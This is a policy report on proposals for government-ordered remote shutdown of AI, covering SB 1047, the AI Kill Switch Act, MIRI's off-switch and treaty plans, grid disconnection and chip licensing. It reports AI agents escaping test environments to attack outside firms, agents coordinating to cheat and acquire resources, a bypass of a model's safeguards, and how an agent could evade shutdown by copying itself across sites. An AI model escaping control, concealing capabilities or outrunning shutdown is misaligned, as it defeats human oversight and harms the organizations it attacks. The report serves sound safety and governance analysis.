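# Should data centers be required to support government-triggered remote shutdown of AI?

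## What a remote shutdown requirement is, and what governments have proposed

A remote shutdown requirement is a legal duty to build or run artificial intelligence (AI) so that someone elsewhere can stop it. The duty can fall on the company that operates an AI model, the owner of the data center where the model runs, or the maker of the chips it runs on. Some proposals also let a government order the shutdown. Members of Congress and California legislators took up the idea in 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. Politicians and newspapers call nearly every version of it a "kill switch". The best-known bills place the duty on AI companies and require little or nothing of data centers.

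A data center is a building full of networked computers, with its own cooling and usually its own backup power. Data centers that serve AI hold thousands of specialized chips, which perform the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Developers first use the chips to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do it.

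Inference takes much less computing power than training. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a given system could therefore run at many sites that are smaller and harder to spot than the few where a developer could have trained it. A regulator that listed every site able to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) could still miss many of the sites able to run it.

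### Ability, authority and layer

The technical ability to stop an AI system can exist without the legal power to order the stop, and vice versa, though public debate often merges them. A company may have a shutdown procedure that works perfectly but that no official can make it use, or it may have lost control of its own model even though an official has full authority over the company. Where the stop takes effect also matters, because a command that works on one company's servers does nothing to a copy of the model running on someone else's.

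*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains this last point for legislators. It starts from industrial safety, where refineries and chemical plants have long had systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. An AI system can be halted at many places, from the hardware and buildings to the software and communications through which the AI acts. The paper calls these places intervention levels. Each has one or more "intervention owners", the people with the technical control to carry out an order. An intervention owner may be neither the technology's developer nor the company that owns it.

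Every level also offers narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block a single internet address or cut the connections among many. Someone in control of a data center can disconnect one chip or the whole site. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or withdrawing access may be enough, whereas an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require owners to coordinate several broad measures at once. Even with the legal power to give orders, an official therefore still has to work out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check afterwards that it worked.

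Colgan and colleagues arrange the options as a ladder, from the most precise to the bluntest:

| Step | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company deploying the model |
| Voluntary network disconnection, or cancelling the AI's credentials | Developer, cloud provider |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer |
| Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator |
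| Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centers |
| Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government |

The third step is developer-level shutdown, in which the company that runs the model stops it through its own software. From the fourth step down, the shutdown acts on infrastructure, regardless of who runs the model. The ladder leaves out chip-level shutdown, for which engineers have proposed hardware that would stop working unless it received a fresh digital license. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group, uses "off-switch" more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI across borders.

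### The first attempts, 2024

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Some press reports said the companies had agreed to a "kill switch", but the commitments gave no government any authority and did not require a mechanism for stopping a model already in use.

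California's legislature went much further the same summer with *SB 1047*, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training of the model and operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control. Developers needed this capability before training began, according to a law-firm summary on Inside Global Tech. The definition did not cover copies that other people held because the developer had published the model's weights or someone had stolen them.

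SB 1047 would also have applied to the owners of computing power, which makes it the nearest precedent for a duty on data centers. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, a committee analysis of an earlier version, describes a "know your customer" rule that would have required operators of computing clusters to check who was renting their machines and to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. The California State Senate's *SB 1047*, another analysis of an earlier version, defines a cluster as machines linked by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of that period, performs roughly 1 to 4 times 10^15 operations per second depending on the number format, so a cluster would need between 25,000 and 100,000 of them to meet the threshold. The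 rule would therefore cover a large training run, but not most of the smaller sites where a finished model could operate.

The state's Attorney General was responsible for enforcing the bill and could sue. The bill dealt with the ability to stop a model but gave no official an emergency power to order a shutdown.

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on August 28, 2024, over opposition from much of Silicon Valley and from business groups, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) described it as a bill on developers of large models and on "those providing the computing power to train such models", so the duty on computing providers had survived in some form to the end. His main complaint, which did not concern the shutdown duty, was that the bill singled out models by size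 and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He said it could therefore give the public a "false sense of security", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state's Chamber of Commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked the governor and argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's lead in AI at risk. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

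### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

The question resurfaced in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored the models after the department lifted the controls later that month.

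So the federal government had already caused a remote shutdown of a frontier model, without a shutdown law or any action at a data center. The company was able to shut the model down, and the government found an existing rule it could use to bring that about. The rule was a poor fit because it concerned foreigners, but its use cut off American users as well. The office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, later complained that the department had "to awkwardly use an export law".

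In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. The agent was OpenAI's and combined one of its GPT models with a model it had not yet released. OpenAI explained that it had been running an internal evaluation that measures models' hacking ability by prompting them to attempt advanced attacks. The agent had left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

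### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to write rules and allow the Secretary to issue emergency orders. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's computer-security arm.

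Coverage depends on a test for the technology and a test for the company. The technology must be an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must operate such a system, or something that incorporates it, and offer it to third parties through a hosted service or similar channel. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering, among other things, how a developer makes its model weights available.

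A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference of the system;
- terminate users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
- shut the system down.

When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated scheme with milder steps, such as slowing the system, cutting its share of computing power, disabling one capability, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

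An emergency order requires a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred, made in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The definition has four branches:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
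- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second branch contains a threshold of harm. The fourth is very broad because its examples include an AI that alters operational rules or safety restrictions without authorization, which agents can do in ordinary software work. The requirement that the ordered action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident" keeps a minor lapse from leading to a full shutdown. The Secretary first judges what is proportionate, and the bill provides for reconsideration and court review.

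A company that receives an order must preserve the model weights and the system's records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance by audit, remote data or inspection. Ordinary violations carry civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. For a company at the revenue threshold, 25 days of penalties at the $20 million rate would equal a year's revenue from the covered product.

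All of these duties fall on companies that operate models and sell access to them. The definition appears to exclude businesses that only lease out buildings or machines, but it could cover a cloud provider that sells access to another company's model. No provision calls for controls in chips or in a site's power supply. If a copy of a model escaped to hardware that its developer did not control, the Secretary could order the developer to act, but the developer might be unable to shut that copy down.

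It is also unclear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face breach. A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behavior under controlled conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The government could answer both points. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which an agent attacking another company's servers has left, and one of the models involved belonged to OpenAI's GPT line. But a company resisting an order would still have a serious argument, and in an emergency the delay while a court considered it could matter more than the ruling.

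Timing alone may explain the mismatch, since Lieu's posted text is timestamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to both the breach and the export-control episode. The bill fits the export-control episode much better, because that case involved commercial models that a company offered to the public and could turn off itself.

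In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Competing bills include S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Kean in the House, both of which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the recent proposals to require AI kill switches.

### California's second attempt

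On September 18, 2026, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to assess several changes to the law, including a required "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent verification organization, a kind of licensed outside auditor, would keep checking that the switch worked. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor was responding to public alarm over several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and attacked other organizations, and that some of the measures under study came from the bill he had vetoed.

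The federal bill has no close equivalent to that last element, since the department's audit follows an order. An untested shutdown procedure may fail when it is first needed, so regular checks address whether a shutdown would work. The order itself did not mention any power for the state to use the switch.

The recommendations that California published on November 18 would add a shutdown requirement. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors. The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that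 the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system. Lieu and Moran's bill would let the Secretary act without waiting for a company to refuse.

California's advisers also propose cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline may matter as much as the shutdown power, because officials cannot order a shutdown over an incident they have not heard about, and an agent attacking other companies' systems could do most of its damage within two weeks. The federal bill keeps the 15-day limit.

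The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and its members cannot introduce bills until December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Congress could complicate the plan with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of advanced AI. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for third-party auditing and incident reporting, and California's scheme relies on both. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline on November 19 that would let more protective state laws stand.

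### The building and its power supply

Since the veto of SB 1047, American proposals have focused on AI developers. In the United Kingdom, a proposed amendment in Parliament would instead create a power to order data centers shut. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system while leaving open how anyone would carry out the decision.

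## The case for an off-switch, and whether it would stop a dangerous system

People who want governments to be able to halt frontier AI development everywhere have written the most detailed plans for doing so. Most of these plans come from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The team's argument combines claims about danger, chips and timing, and a reader can accept some without the others.

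### The argument for building the ability first

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) starts from four risks: loss of control, in which AI systems pursuing unintended goals could disempower humanity; misuse, for example to design biological weapons; war, which an AI arms race could set off; and a concentration of power that could entrench an authoritarian government. Loss of control matters most, because humanity could probably survive the other three but could not recover from extinction.

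In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Automated training sets a model's weights, and engineers cannot read goals from those weights or write goals into them. Current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

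Scher and colleagues do not defend this claim in full, but argue that even a modest probability of disaster is enough. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that no government accepts a risk that large in other fields. A reader who thinks the probability is far lower has much less reason to want a worldwide halt, but might still want a way to stop a system that criminals are misusing.

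Governments could intervene in AI through computing power. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. People can copy algorithms and carry them across borders, but frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which come from a few dozen advanced factories. Officials can count these chips, inspect them and switch them off. This argument is strongest for training, because running a trained model needs far fewer chips in one place.

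MIRI's *Summary* of the team's research agenda, published in April 2026, argues that governments should start building an off-switch before they agree on whether to use it, because it could take years to build. If they then recognized an AI disaster as a "warning shot", they could impose a short pause while they arranged a longer one. They might also act earlier, because a warning may never come. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes the job harder, as chips spread and governments gain reasons to build secret facilities.

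Of the team's claims, this one depends least on the others. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still see that officials could not compile a register of the world's AI chips during an emergency. MIRI goes further and calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt such a technology. That is open to dispute, because whoever held this ability could also use it for other purposes.

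### What the interventions would restrict

Barnett and colleagues list 35 interventions in six groups and rate how ready the technology is for each. They rate 15 as high, meaning no technological hurdle remains; 12 as medium, meaning real-world use would take significant effort; and 8 as low, meaning no working prototype exists.

| Group | Examples | What it would restrict | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
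| Chip location | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centers, chips that report their position | Hidden stocks of chips | High for shipments and inspections, low for self-reporting chips |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new factories, controlling equipment, closing factories | Supply of new computing power | High for detecting and closing factories, medium for equipment controls |
| Compute monitoring | Caps on training, controls at data centers, controls inside chips | Large training runs and, where necessary, inference | High for caps and data center controls, low for controls inside chips |
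| Other monitoring | Mandatory reports, outside evaluations, whistleblowers, espionage | Secret or unsafe development | High for these examples, low for automated auditors |
| Limiting proliferation | Securing model weights, limiting publication of models | Spread of dangerous models | High for limits on publication, medium for securing weights |
| Research | Banning some work on algorithms, tracking key researchers | Progress that lets developers manage with fewer chips | High for tracking people, medium for bans |

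The ratings support putting a duty on data centers. Barnett and colleagues give high ratings to controls at the building, in which they include switches for the chips inside, and low ratings to controls built into the chips. A government could therefore require building controls years before built-in chip controls became available. However, the ratings cover only technology, not cost or politics. Barnett and colleagues call their assessments "preliminary best estimates", and the team's web page for *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes the ideas as "relatively nascent".

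They also distinguish between restrictions on training, on inference and on post-training (further training that adapts a finished model). They argue that governments have to concentrate on inference if dangerous systems already exist. The events of summer 2026 suggest that this is already partly the case. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was already running, so a ban on new training would not have stopped it.

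One of the team's plans would bypass data centers by pausing the production of new AI chips worldwide. Advanced chip factories are few, large and fragile, so rival states could confirm that the others had stopped without inspecting anyone's computers. But existing chips would keep working, including those already running a dangerous system.

### Four scenarios and a draft treaty

The off-switch belongs to one of four paths that Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think governments might take:

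- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries together build the means to restrict AI, and later probably use them for a long moratorium.
- **US National Project:** the US government races to superintelligence in order to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** governments leave most decisions to the companies, much as they did in early 2026.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** states keep one another's AI projects in check by threatening to disrupt them.

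Barnett and Scher conclude that only the path through an off-switch avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. This ranking depends heavily on how hard they expect alignment to be, because that makes any path where development continues look more dangerous. If alignment proved easier, the other paths would look considerably safer, although the dangers of war and misuse would remain.

Scher and colleagues turn the preferred path into a draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal, training between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and training below 10^22 would be unrestricted. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, since training the openly published models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B had already used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 ×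 10^24 operations, respectively.

The agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. California's SB 1047 would have applied to clusters of at least 25,000. If each of the 16 chips sustained 10^15 operations a second, they would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the threshold for prohibited training. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore do some training that required approval, but it would be very slow to reach the prohibited level.

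Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Ordinary consumer computers could eventually train such a model. The agreement would therefore also ban some research, which they concede is controversial and normally a bad idea.

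Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a violator's project. The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some of AI's benefits, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued for a worldwide shutdown well before the team drafted its treaty. In 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky replied in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down their large chip clusters, track every AI chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved.

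To enforce the limits, he wrote, states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Readers who share his near-certainty about extinction may find that risk reasonable, but for anyone less sure it is a serious drawback of the policy.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. They suggest international monitoring for any group of more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, half the limit in the draft agreement.

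A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) added the incidents of 2026 to their case. By their account, agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI disclosed its part only in late July. These events show that agents can act against their operators' wishes for weeks before the public finds out. They are good evidence for closer monitoring, but weaker evidence that only a global halt would help.

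### A treaty and a switch held by one government

The draft treaty's limits would apply at all times to every site above a certain size, and rival governments would check one another's data centers. An emergency power such as the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would take effect only after officials learned of an incident. It would target a particular system or company and would apply only within the country's borders.

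A halt fails if one capable country carries on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. An emergency power, by contrast, can succeed without foreign cooperation if the dangerous system runs only on machines within the country.

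Members of Britain's House of Lords asked for emergency shutdown powers in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government refused, and the Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). The government reasoned that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, citing the BBC).

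Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sympathized with the British parliament's decision to reject an AI off-switch. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report, describes his view that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the whole infrastructure. This is a strong objection to a plan to keep foreign models out of Britain, but a weaker one when a harmful agent is running in a British data center, because closing that site would at least stop that copy.

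More than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the more ambitious policy, a ban on superintelligence proposed by Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament. The government also rejected the ban, saying it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

People can support narrower powers without accepting MIRI's premises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy nonprofit, endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act as a "commonsense safeguard". Its president, Brad Carson, said that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch" (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). Carson meant a company's ability to stop its own product, which is much narrower than what MIRI means by an "off switch".

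*AI models are escaping their cages*, an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, uses MIRI's term "warning shots" for the year's incidents. These incidents include three cases since April in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside companies during security tests. Lieu concludes, more modestly, that the government needs a way to intervene.

Some campaigners want both national controls and a treaty. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, is the lead author of one such plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024). As Barnett and colleagues summarize it, the plan would start with national licensing based on computing power and add a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades.

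### Cutting the power

All of these proposals assume that someone can make the machines stop. In the Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues examine this assumption for a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. They reason that if civilization were threatened, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. The license gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so a duty on the developer would not help.

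Each of the ladder's later steps has a weakness. The data center's operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach. Cutting the network means contacting many private companies, and missing one connection could defeat the effort. Cutting the electricity would not be an easier route. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting a site on the grounds that its computers are harming people thousands of miles away.

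Officials have some power over data centers' electricity, but it is meant to protect the grid. The Spokesman-Review reported that a Texas law of June 2025 allows power cuts to data centers when the grid runs short. According to Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, a federal emergency order in October 2026 authorized an electricity distributor to direct large customers to backup power, which leaves the computers running.

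Backup power is also the main physical obstacle. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that when a power line failed outside Washington, 3.1 gigawatts of data center demand switched to backup in about 30 seconds, twice as much as in a similar event in 2024. ZURB is a design firm, so its figures need confirmation from a grid authority.

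Colgan and colleagues therefore call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best. The remaining option is a court order requiring the operator, who controls both the grid connection and the generators, to shut everything down. But Heatmap News notes that this process could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. These findings strengthen the case for a duty on data centers in particular. If the law required operators to be able to cut both grid and generator power on a valid order, officials would not need the utility and could settle the legal questions in advance.

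### Copies, small sites and foreign hardware

Even a reliable switch stops only what runs at its site, and officials have to find that site. A frontier training run shows up in chip deliveries and electricity use, but a running agent may occupy only a small part of an ordinary commercial data center with many other customers, and the building may not look unusual.

Copying makes the problem worse, because shutting down one copy leaves the others intact. Powerful systems also run across many machines, so "there's no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward while a system remains inside known data centers, but they are unsure that any method would work once it has spread widely to personal computers. Copies abroad also raise a legal problem, because an American or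 British order does not bind a foreign operator.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Shutdown powers can help only in the costly cases. For the impossible ones, Gruetzemacher recommends investing in resilience beforehand, so that an AI system has fewer things to attack. Colgan and colleagues similarly qualify their own analysis, saying that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

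MIRI's answer is a draft worldwide agreement to track chips. Governments would search for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory. A system could then move only to hardware that a member government already monitored, or to very small clusters. The 16-chip limit applies whatever the chips are used for, so it would also bring many inference sites under monitoring.

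Very small clusters remain a gap. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a copy of DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues designed the agreement mainly to prevent anyone from training dangerous models, and they acknowledge that controlling inference would take "more invasive measures". If dangerous models already exist, governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips or accept that some copies will be beyond their control. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant controls inside the chips will eventually allow finer monitoring with fewer inspections, but they would begin by giving inspectors physical access.

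## How chips could be disabled remotely, and what the designers advise

Unlike a switch in a data center, controls inside chips would work wherever the chips were, even in a building that no official knew about. Engineers and policy researchers have published several designs since 2024, and MIRI hopes for something like them in its treaty plan. Most of the designers were thinking of smuggled chips or international agreements, and they are more cautious about remote disabling than the recent debate about kill switches suggests.

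### Stop commands and expiring licenses

A chip with a stop command runs normally until it receives an authenticated message to stop. A chip with an operating license needs a valid digital permission to run, and stops if nobody renews the permission before it expires.

A stop command can take effect almost at once, and a network failure leaves lawful chips running, but the command works only if it reaches the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call letting a license expire "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop signal. If a smuggler kept chips in a shielded room with no internet connection, a stop command would not reach them, but they would still stop working when their license expired.

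If the owner cooperates and still controls the machines, a stop command or the owner's power switch is enough. Licenses matter when the owner refuses to act, when nobody can find the owner, or when a hostile AI system controls the network that would carry the command.

### How a license works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that manufacturers could install on existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. It has four steps:

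1. **Identity.** Every chip has a unique number that is very hard to change. Without one, an owner could use a single license on thousands of chips.
2. **Permission.** A regulator creates a small file that names the chip, gives a license number and states how much computing the chip may do. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can confirm the signature but cannot produce one.
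3. **Check.** When the chip starts, its firmware checks the identity and the signature, and confirms that the chip has not used this license before. The manufacturer signs the firmware as well, so the chip will not start with an altered or outdated version.
4. **Expiry.** The chip counts down its allowance as it works. At zero it halts until the owner supplies another license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip, that is about a week of continuous work. Because the meter counts clock cycles rather than calendar time, an owner who expected a shutdown could save up licenses in advance. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licenses, regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old ones.

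The chip does not need a permanent connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the chip can check a license offline, and that the owner can bring in renewals periodically, by hand if necessary.

### How long should a license last?

Suppose, as an illustration not taken from any particular proposal, that a license lasts T days, that each chip runs continuously and renews only when its license expires, and that expiry dates are spread evenly across all chips. If the regulator refuses to renew licenses, a chip that has just received one keeps running for another T days. If the licensing service breaks down, chips in legitimate use will also stop as their licenses expire.

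| | 30-day license | 1-day license |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a chip runs after a refusal | 30 days | 1 day |
| Average time a chip runs after a refusal | 15 days | 12 hours |
| Lawful chips that stop if the service fails for 12 hours | 1.7% | 50% |
| Lawful chips that stop if the service fails for a day | 3.3% | 100% |

A 30-day license would be adequate against smuggling, since few people would buy a chip that stops working within a month. It would be almost useless against an AI agent that hacks into hospitals over a weekend. A one-day license would be better against such an agent, but every AI data center would then depend on the licensing service every day.

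Any protection against a breakdown of the licensing service also delays a shutdown, because in both cases the chip simply receives no new license. For example, if every chip renewed halfway through a 30-day license, the chips could keep running through a 15-day failure of the service, but they would also run for at least 15 days after a refusal.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design with stronger hardware. It recommends licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communications by satellite or carry renewals to the site on a storage device. A chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Officials who knew where a dangerous system was running could therefore keep the site from restarting by briefly cutting its power and refusing new licenses. The same feature would be a hazard in a blackout, because lawful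 data centers could not restart either until the licensing service issued new licenses.

### What CNAS, RAND and others proposed

Two reports published in January 2024 introduced operating licenses for AI chips. One of them, *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centers. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator.

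The report gives two examples of when to withhold a license: the owner obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement, or the user refuses a legally required check. Neither example involves an AI system that has escaped control, although Axios called the idea the "proposed ultimate kill switch" in September 2026.

CNAS says that chipmakers already sell much of the technology. iPhones use similar functions to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But manufacturers do not usually design these products to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection. It advises starting with firmware licenses on exports to places where smuggling is likely, and relying on the technology in places like China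 only after substantial testing. In a follow-up that December, CNAS (2024) warned that hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning functions in a chip or its firmware that verify or limit its use, include "both desirable and undesirable possibilities".

The other report was *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND, which calls this "offline licensing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as cutting an AI chip to 1% of its normal computing performance when its license expires. That would ruin a smuggler's business, but it would be much less effective against a rogue agent in a large data center, because 100,000 chips at 1% can still do as much arithmetic as 1,000 at full speed, which is more than enough to run a frontier model.

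Petrie takes from RAND's report the point that the most important attacks to prevent are cheap ones that work on thousands of chips, and the suggestion that a chip should compare several meters to detect tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a later paper that Kulp co-wrote, still treats offline licensing as a future use.

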